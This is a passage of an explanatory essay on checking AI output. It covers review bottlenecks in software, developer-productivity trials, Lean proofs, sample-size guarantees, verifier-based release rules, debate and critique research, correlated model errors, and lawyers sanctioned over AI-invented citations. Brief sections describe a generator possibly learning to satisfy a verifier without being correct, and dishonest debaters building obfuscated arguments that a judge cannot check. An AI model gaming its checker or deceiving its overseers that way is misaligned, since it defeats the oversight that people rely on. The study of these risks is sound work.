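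When the worker decides whether to delegate, a better AI can make the results worse, because the employer usually has more at stake than the worker. Suppose a worker can't spot any of the AI's errors. In Huang and colleagues' numbers, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time, the worker would lose 1.4 units on average by delegating, which is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the worker would lose only 0.7 units, and so delegates. The improvement in the AI therefore lowers the success rate from 75 to 70 percent. The employer loses 1.3 units on average and gets back only 0.3 from the worker's lower effort.

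The workers in this model are neither lazy nor biased, which makes the model a useful addition to the research on overreliance. But a worker who delegates without checking lowers the success rate only if the AI is worse at the task than the worker, and by late 2026 that is true of fewer tasks than when most of the experiments took place. In the model, the problem also shrinks if the employer can observe checking and rewards workers for it.

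Huang and colleagues use one clinician's records to show how to fit the model to data. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts' diagnosis completely in 17 when working alone and in 15 when working with the AI, which took about a third less time. The AI alone matched it in 14. These results imply a detection rate of 9 percent. That estimate depends on the difference between 14 and 15 cases, so it only illustrates the method, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test.

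### A company that doubled its output

Software is the best field for testing whether delegation saves time once checking is included, because companies keep records of both the work and the checking. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. It is uncertain how much of this rise was due to AI. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month gives an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once, so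 it could be due to better models or to something else.

Checking did not keep pace with the company's pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19 to about 84 percent. Because the total grew so much, on these figures the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number with written human comments also rose, by roughly two-thirds.

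The company was in effect putting less effort into checking each change. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many more errors got through and how much harm they did. The available signs are reassuring. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, though they warn that such measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Counting reversals can also miss errors because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems.

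AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other changes of similar size in the same month. Much of that time may have been waiting rather than reading. The cost formula omits waiting, which grows faster than the workload. In the simplest textbook queue, a reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day and receives 8 takes half a day on average to return each one. If 9.5 arrive each day, the average rises to two days. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how faster first drafts can slow a whole workflow in this way. Review can take longer because clear writing is no longer a sign of careful work, and missed errors create extra work later.

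The pattern is less clear in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public AI research and development projects, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific AI users account for most of it.

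### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether the extra code becomes software people can use. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases.

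Demirer and colleagues explain this with human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version with a single stage shows how strong this is. Let *x* be the amount of code and *e* the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25, output is

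(½*x*⁻³ + ½*e*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, a 180 percent increase in the amount of code raises output by 24 percent, and an infinite increase raises it by 26 percent. Beyond a certain point, only more or better human work at the later stages would help.

Checking is only part of that human work, which also includes deciding what to build and getting people to agree on it. A release may also contain more than it used to, so 30 percent more releases could mean more than 30 percent more software. But although developers published more new apps from mid-2025 on, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four app marketplaces studied. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

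### Checks that someone else pays for

The cost formula includes everyone's time, but the person who prompts the AI may spend only *a*. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) call the result "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. According to *The hidden cost of workslop*, BetterUp's summary of a survey of 1,150 US desk workers, 40 percent had received workslop in the previous month and lost an average of 1 hour 56 minutes per incident. BetterUp estimates that this costs $186 a month for each affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

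A BetterUp researcher told AB magazine that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, as it seems to, only about $32 a month is due to AI, and the annual cost to the company falls to about $1.5 million. Even these lower figures rely on people's guesses about how long they would otherwise have spent, and BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells coaching to employers concerned about it.

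The claim that AI shifts work onto recipients is easier to believe than the dollar amount. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9 percent) described this shift, with recipients having to verify claims, shorten the text or redo it. Some senders attach a warning that the content is AI-generated and needs checking. One recipient complained that "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), developers make the same complaint about code, which saves its authors time but takes more of the reviewers' time.

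Leaving the check to the recipient can be efficient if the recipient is better at it. In the forecasting example, a novice who sends the agent's work straight to the specialist reduces the total cost from $488 to $228, but only if the specialist knows that nobody has checked the work and has time to check it. Senders who hide that the work is unchecked may lose their colleagues' respect. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of the people surveyed saw colleagues who had sent them workslop as less creative, capable or reliable.

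### Do developers finish sooner?

The most direct test is to time people on the same kind of task with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, did this for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed, although the developers had expected it to reduce their time by 24 percent and afterwards thought it had reduced it by 20 percent.

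Checking explains only part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found from screen recordings that the developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Even without this review and cleanup, the tasks would have taken around 8 percent longer than they did without AI. The developers knew these projects extremely well, so they could do the work quickly themselves, and the AI lacked much of their tacit knowledge. In terms of the formula, the human alternative cost much less than $400 and the error rate was much higher than 10 percent.

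Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the original trial (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for new recruits (15 percent less to 9 percent more), METR (2026) reported in February. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand, which are the tasks where delegation saves the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer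 productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, found speedups of 5 to 25 percent, depending on the tasks and developers considered.

By mid-2026 the gains were probably larger, but the evidence for them is weaker. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output there, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it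 was before 2025. That assumption is hard to verify from the amount of merged code if Anthropic's reviewers now check each line less carefully, as reviewers did at the company He et al. studied.

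## Gaining assurance without mastering the subject

Every check discussed so far depends on a person who can tell a bad output from a good one. A marketing manager who can't judge an AI's forecasts, and can't pay an analyst to read each one, can still run a test that someone else wrote, have an analyst judge a random sample, ask a second AI system to criticise the forecasts, or trace their claims to sources. These options all take less expertise, but each still needs some, often at a step that is easy to overlook.

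### Tests and machine-checked proofs

An expert can do the judging in advance by writing a test. An analyst could write a short program that compares the outcome column of any cancellation forecast with the cancellation dates in the billing system. Any manager could then use it to catch the circular forecast without knowing what label leakage is. But a test covers only the faults its author thought of and the inputs it is run on.

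Formal verification can cover every input. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what should be true, in a formal language. A program called a proof checker then confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Many mathematicians use a checker called Lean. According to lecture notes from MIT, its users have to trust only the kernel, the part that checks finished proofs, and can treat everything else, including code written by an AI model, as "untrusted search". Even a model that often makes things up can therefore produce a proof that people can rely on.

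In November 2026 a Claude model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, passed six checkers. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and no human has read it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). This is less worrying because a mathematician who knows the language Lean can read the statement of the hypothesis, which takes only a few lines.

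Some trust is still involved. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof, so it makes sense to run more than one checker. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". It is an unusually good authority, though, because anyone with a big enough computer can run the check again.

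### Does the statement say what was meant?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

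About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. This is encouraging, but three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence about the other 400 or so manuscripts without code, because hardly anyone could have read them by then.

For the rest, the code doesn't always cover the paper's main result either. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalising mathematics, reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and didn't claim that it covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. The same issue arose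 in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean had accepted one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, while the papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spheres.

A statement can also seem correct when it is wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that most readers would accept. That version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would never accept a proof of it.

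A mistake that makes a formal statement false is at least exposed when the statement can't be proved. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customers by spending and specifies only that "the output is in order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a proof checker will confirm it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same customers as the input. A person can notice this omission without any skill in logic, but they need to know what the list is for and think to ask what else would satisfy the wording.

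In research mathematics, even reading the statement can take a specialist. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library, which experts have checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI system proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made it false.

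Even running the checker can be hard. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend the author one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Proofs about software

Most people depend on software, even though they will never need a mathematical theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification of this kind used to take experts years.

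The project got its specifications with little extra work because the libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed them huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether anything crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications that no input can crash the library, which Claude then had to prove. People can ask for this guarantee without knowing what the library is for. When a proof failed because of a real bug, Claude could find and fix the bug. It found hundreds this way, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

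The guarantee has limits that a buyer could easily miss. It applies only to inputs under 64 megabytes, at 239 entry points (where the fuzz tests feed data in), on a mathematical model of a particular chip and operating system, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. It also doesn't show that a library gives the right answer. A payroll program that underpays everyone by 10 percent might never crash. Faults like this, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, are called logic bugs, and they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026).

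To rule out logic bugs, someone has to write down what the program should do. Occasionally a published standard already exists. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, matches its standard. No such standard exists for a good marketing forecast or a contract that protects a bicycle shop.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this being true, but the mathematics manuscripts support their claim. Proofs have certainly become easier to produce. The mathematician Scott Armstrong reports that formalising research mathematics went from possible to easy in about six months. *Autoformalization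 is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes one case in which he and his collaborators produced a 414,000-line formalisation of work on the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours.

A proof also covers only what is in the specification. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of an earlier set of its results. The mathematicians who complained also wanted the company to meet the field's academic standards, which proof checkers don't test.

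### What 59 good answers can show

When there is no specification, an expert can judge a sample of the outputs instead of all of them. Suppose an AI system reads supplier contracts and records the notice period in each. A lawyer checks a random sample and finds no errors. How many contracts must the lawyer check before the company can reasonably say the error rate is below 5 percent?

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random outputs are all correct is

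(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

With an error rate of 5 percent, the chance of 58 correct outputs in a row is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1 percent, and the chance of 59 is 4.8 percent. So if the lawyer reads 59 outputs and finds no errors, the result supports an error rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a rate of 5 percent or more would produce 59 correct outputs in a row less than one time in 20. Supporting an error rate below 1 percent at the same confidence takes 299 correct outputs in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. The number needed is approximately 3 divided by the error rate.

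These numbers are small, and they don't depend on how many contracts the company has. The lawyer doesn't need to know how the AI works, and the manager can rely on the result without knowing any law. But a good system will often fail the test. If its true error rate is 2 percent, well inside the limit, it has only a 30 percent chance of getting 59 outputs in a row right. A larger sample can support the 5 percent claim even if the lawyer finds one error in it, but the lawyer should set its size, 93, in advance. Drawing a fresh 59 after each failure is cheating, because a system with a 5 percent error rate would have about a 39 percent chance of passing at least one of ten such attempts.

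The arithmetic also assumes that the lawyer recognises every error. If the lawyer were no better than the raters of the teaching videos, who caught 44 percent of the planted errors, 59 clean contracts would support only an error rate below about 11 percent. Supporting a rate below 5 percent would take 135 clean contracts, assuming the lawyer misses errors at random. If the lawyer never recognises a certain kind of error, even a larger sample would not reveal it.

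Sampling gives an average over many similar tasks, which is of little use to someone with one contract. It also counts all errors equally, so a 2 percent error rate that is fine when the errors are spread evenly may not be fine when they are all in the largest contracts.

### Releasing some answers and holding back the rest

Relying on an average can also lead to unnecessary review, because an AI system may be too unreliable overall to use unchecked and yet have a recognisable group of answers that are nearly always right. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a way to find such a group and use expert judgements to show that its answers are safe enough to use without review.

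In their setup, one AI model (the generator) answers a question, and another (the verifier) scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The generator can then try again. A release rule has two settings, the score an answer needs and the number of attempts allowed. The first answer to reach the score goes out without human review. If none does, a human expert takes over the task.

To choose a rule, the company runs pilot tasks, each with a randomly chosen score requirement, and experts judge the answers that pass. For each rule, the company then calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit, say 5 percent. If there are no errors, this is the 0.95*ⁿ* calculation again.

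Cho and Sun tried 30 rules, combining three score requirements (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) with limits of one to ten attempts. With that many rules, a bad one might look good by luck, so they demand stronger evidence for each to keep the chance of approving any bad rule to at most 10 percent. If they had tried only one rule, 45 error-free answers would have met that standard. With 30, a rule that allows all ten attempts is guaranteed approval only after 88 error-free answers. Among the approved rules, the method picks the one that seems to release the most answers.

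They tested this on questions about company financial reports, with gpt-5.4-mini as the generator and gpt-6-luna as the verifier. With 1,000 evaluations, the AI handled 2.50 percent of new questions on average without human review, and with 5,000 it handled 24.17 percent. In both cases, about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong.

The whole increase in automation comes from the method approving one rule more often as experts judge more answers. The rule requires a perfect score within ten attempts and releases 25 percent of the answers. Cho and Sun repeated the procedure 30 times at each number of evaluations. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved the rule in 3 runs and sent everything to people in the rest. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29. A company runs the procedure only once, so it would get either 25 percent automation or none. More evaluations make approval more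 likely without changing how good the rule is.

Thousands of evaluations are needed because most are of no use for the strictest rule, which requires a perfect score. Many more answers reach 0.90 or 0.95 than reach 1.00, so by a rough calculation from the reported rates, no more than about 130 of the first 1,000 evaluated answers came from runs that used that rule. If evaluating an answer costs as much as handling a task, a company would have to process about 20,000 further tasks to recover the cost of 5,000 evaluations, although it could presumably use the pilot answers too. A company willing to risk choosing the strictest rule from the start would need far fewer evaluations.

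The alternative is to trust the verifier, which Cho and Sun show is risky. When they released any answer that had scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 for three or five consecutive rounds, they automated 77 to 87 percent of the questions, but 5.7 to 8.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. A company could not have learned that error rate from the scores. Cho and Sun also prove that running the AI more often can't replace expert judgements, because a system with an error rate just within the acceptable limit can produce the same scores as one just above it. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the limit. In one simulation, a margin of 5 percentage points required 600 evaluations and a margin of 1 point required 16,300.

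The financial test is less realistic than it looks, because no finance experts took part. The "expert" judgements came from an improved version of the benchmark's automatic grader, which the researcher corrected with AI help. The study also left out 377 questions whose answers remained unclear, though such questions are common in real work. The 1.2 percent figure is three wrong answers out of 250. On a harder set of questions, 800 evaluations were never enough to approve any rule at the 5 percent limit.

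### What breaks a sampling guarantee

The guarantee in Cho and Sun's method holds only while the models, their instructions and the mix of tasks stay the same. The same limit applies to the lawyer's 59 contracts. If a developer replaces the model, even with a better one, the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The new model probably makes fewer errors overall, but it may make them on different tasks, or the verifier may give it perfect scores more readily.

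A change in the mix of tasks can do more damage and be harder to notice. Suppose an AI system gets 1 percent of simple contracts wrong and 30 percent of complicated ones. If 90 percent of the contracts are simple, the overall error rate is 3.9 percent, and the system may pass a test that allows 5 percent. If that result leads the company to send it a larger share of complicated contracts, until they make up half the total, the error rate rises to 15.5 percent even though the AI hasn't changed. An expert can limit this risk by sampling simple and complicated contracts separately, but somebody has to know in advance which features make a contract complicated.

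The sample also has to be random. If staff send the lawyer the outputs that worried them, or the ones they happened to have open, the formula doesn't apply. The easiest protection is to keep sampling a few outputs at random after the system is in use.

### Critics and debate

Sampling and proofs both leave the judging of an individual output to someone or something else. AI critics are meant to help the person who has to judge it.

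In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study how non-specialists can get good answers from an AI model. She called it sandwiching because the model sits between non-specialists, who have less knowledge of the task than the model, and specialists, who can still tell whether its answers are right. The non-specialists try to get good answers from the model by any method except asking a specialist, and the specialists then mark the results. If a method works here, it may also work on tasks where no specialist is available to mark the answers.

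In an early experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable model while answering exam questions and questions about long texts (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). People with the model did substantially better than either the model alone or people working without it. This was encouraging because nobody had designed the chats to expose errors.

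Critique is a more deliberate method, in which a model points out faults in an output. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. It caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. But these contractors could read code. If a model raises ten objections to a marketing manager's forecast and seven of them are valid, she still has to work out which ones to accept.

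Debate is meant to help people check an AI's answers without mastering the subject. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides who won. The three researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, because the honest side can keep challenging the weakest point until the dispute comes down to something the judge can see.

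The bicycle-shop owner's contract shows how this might work. One system argues that the English translation is accurate. The other replies that the translation uses "warranty" in two clauses where the German has two different words, *Gewährleistung* and *Garantie*. The owner can't read German, but she can see that the two words are different. The first system might answer that they are synonyms, and the second might then quote the section of the German civil code on one of them. The owner will probably stop being able to follow the argument at some point, but by then she will know which word to ask a lawyer about.

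The early results were mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Later experiments with several rounds went better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help.

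However, these judges were able to understand the text and only lacked access to it. A debater could settle many points by quoting a sentence, which the software confirmed was in the story, but expertise is harder to convey in a quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

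Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to real disputes in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged factual claims about Covid-19, and some held beliefs that made them likely to judge wrongly. Judges were about 10 percent more accurate with a debate between two AI systems than with advice from one. Human judges were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 78.5 percent for AI judges given human-like personas. That improvement still leaves people wrong about three claims in ten, which is too often for someone approving a contract.

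In a more recent experiment on critics by Cho and Sun, an AI model rather than a person did the judging. The verifier's feedback raised the share of correct answers from 54 percent at the first attempt to 78 percent at the second and 89 percent at the tenth. But on the hard questions, 13 percent of the answers that reached a score of 0.90 at the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25 percent of those that reached it later. The questions that needed more attempts may have been harder, or the generator may have become better at satisfying the verifier without getting the answer right. The second possibility is a concern for anyone who lets two systems argue until they agree.

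*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Beth Barnes, 2020) describes a deeper problem with debate. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is false still can't find the mistake. The judge then has to weigh a detailed case against a bare claim that it contains an error somewhere. This is unlikely to happen in experiments with short stories, because the evidence fits on a few pages, but it might well happen in a debate about a tax structure or a large piece of software.

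### A second system that makes the same mistakes

Many people who can't judge an answer ask another AI system the same question. As with human experts, agreement between two systems is weaker evidence that the answer is right if they tend to get the same questions wrong.

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about contracts, and each gets 100 wrong. A lawyer handles the questions they disagree on, and the company accepts their shared answer to the rest. The table compares systems whose errors are independent with systems that share 60 of their 100 errors.

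| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Only one wrong (lawyer decides) | 180 | 80 |
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Answers accepted without a lawyer | 820 | 920 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The systems that share errors look better because they agree more often and cost less in lawyers' fees, but the company accepts six times as many wrong answers. Nobody can detect those extra errors without knowing the right answers, so an expert has to check a sample of the cases where the systems agree, though companies are more likely to check the disagreements.

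There is good evidence that real models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. So as models improve, a second model checking the first will find fewer mistakes, partly because the first makes fewer and partly because the two more often share those that remain. Catalini and colleagues warn that shared errors create false confidence when AI is used to verify AI, though they argue from theory and don't measure how often this happens.

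A second system is more useful if it works in a different way. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built one for reports on damaged medical devices. It uses fixed rules, which don't share a language model's tendencies, to compare dates, serial numbers and other exact details in the AI's draft with the original records. For example, it treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags a wrong serial number. For ordinary sentences it has to use a neural network that measures how similar they are in meaning to the source. The system caught over 83 percent of invented details and 72 percent of invented statements. It can't check whether the records are right or whether the report draws a sensible conclusion from them.

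### Citations

A citation lets readers make this kind of comparison themselves. Checking whether a page supports a claim takes much less expertise than judging whether the claim is true. But readers have to open the page, because it may not support the claim. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested medical answers and found that about 30 percent of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Newer models probably do better, but links look just as reassuring when the sources don't support the answer.

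Some checks require expertise even when the source supports the AI's statement. A shop owner can confirm that a court ruling contains the sentence her chatbot quoted, but she is unlikely to know whether a higher court has overturned the ruling or whether lawyers would have cited a different case.

Rishub Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, gave people an AI assistant to help them check facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and the evidence. A manager who wants to check a claim may therefore do better to ask a second AI system for the relevant passages and read them before asking for its verdict.

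## What law and professional rules ask of the person who delegates

If the marketing manager acts on a worthless forecast, she answers mainly to her boss. A lawyer who files a brief or an auditor who signs off a company's accounts can also have to answer to a court or a regulator. Lawyers have long used clerks and auditors have needed actuaries, so both professions have old rules about relying on other people's work. Courts and ethics committees now apply these rules to AI.

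### Three duties

Suppose an American lawyer asks an AI system to review a client's supply contract under German law. The lawyer has a duty of competence, which means knowing enough law to advise the client, and a duty of supervision, which means choosing a suitable system, instructing it properly and reviewing its output. If the advice is wrong, the lawyer has to answer for it and can't just refer the client to the company that made the AI.

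Under all the rules discussed here, the person or organisation that delegates stays answerable, but they can draw on someone else's competence. The American Bar Association (ABA) model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, allow a lawyer who doesn't know German law to take a case that involves it and bring in a lawyer who does. Auditors can rely on specialists in fields they have never studied. In the EU, a company that uses a high-risk AI system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, but its directors needn't be able to do the job themselves. In each case, the competence comes from a person (or, in auditing, a firm), and delegators can't make up for their own ignorance simply by pointing out how capable the AI is.

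### Formal Opinion 512

Formal Opinion 512 (2024), an advisory opinion from the ABA's ethics committee, applies the ABA's rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts in AI. They can get that understanding by studying the tool or by asking someone who knows it.

How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the committee's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and finding the summaries accurate. This is the sampling described in the previous section, though the committee gives no sample size or acceptable error rate. But the committee says lawyers may not leave tasks that call for professional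 judgement to AI alone.

So a lawyer can rely on others for knowledge of AI, but must exercise legal judgement personally or get it from another lawyer. The marketing manager, by contrast, may know a lot about chatbots but can't judge a forecast.

Courts have added fairly little to lawyers' existing duties. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring anyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the generated text. The court dropped the idea after many commenters replied that lawyers already have to submit accurate information, as Chief Judge Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* also says the duty to confirm the authorities one cites is not new.

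### What would have caught the false citations

In *Fletcher*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to write most or all of a brief, had taken no steps to verify it, and had then given misleading answers about how the errors arose. The judges listed 21 faults, some of which would take more legal knowledge to catch than others.

| Fault in the brief | Check that would have caught it | Legal training needed |
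|---|---|---|
| 16 invented quotations, 15 from court opinions and one from the opponent's brief | Search the document for the quoted words | None |
| A ruling described as reversing penalties that it had upheld | Read how the case ended | Very little |
| A claim that the opponent never served a certain motion | Look in the case file | Very little |
| Three rulings cited for legal points they don't support | Read the rulings | Usually some |

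A careful assistant with no law degree could probably have found 18 of the 21, but only by opening the documents. A word search might also have caught one of the three unsupported points, because the ruling never mentions the kind of review for which the brief cited it. Elrod writes that AI fabrications are now often false quotations from real cases, so confirming that a case exists is no longer enough.

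In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit penalised two immigration lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) for briefs that contained nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. It fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months, according to Toohey's *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*. A law student had drafted the briefs. The lawyers "reviewed" them, but no licensed attorney read the cited cases, according to *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, a law firm's note that quotes the order. The court called this an "extraordinary confession", Varona (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations*.

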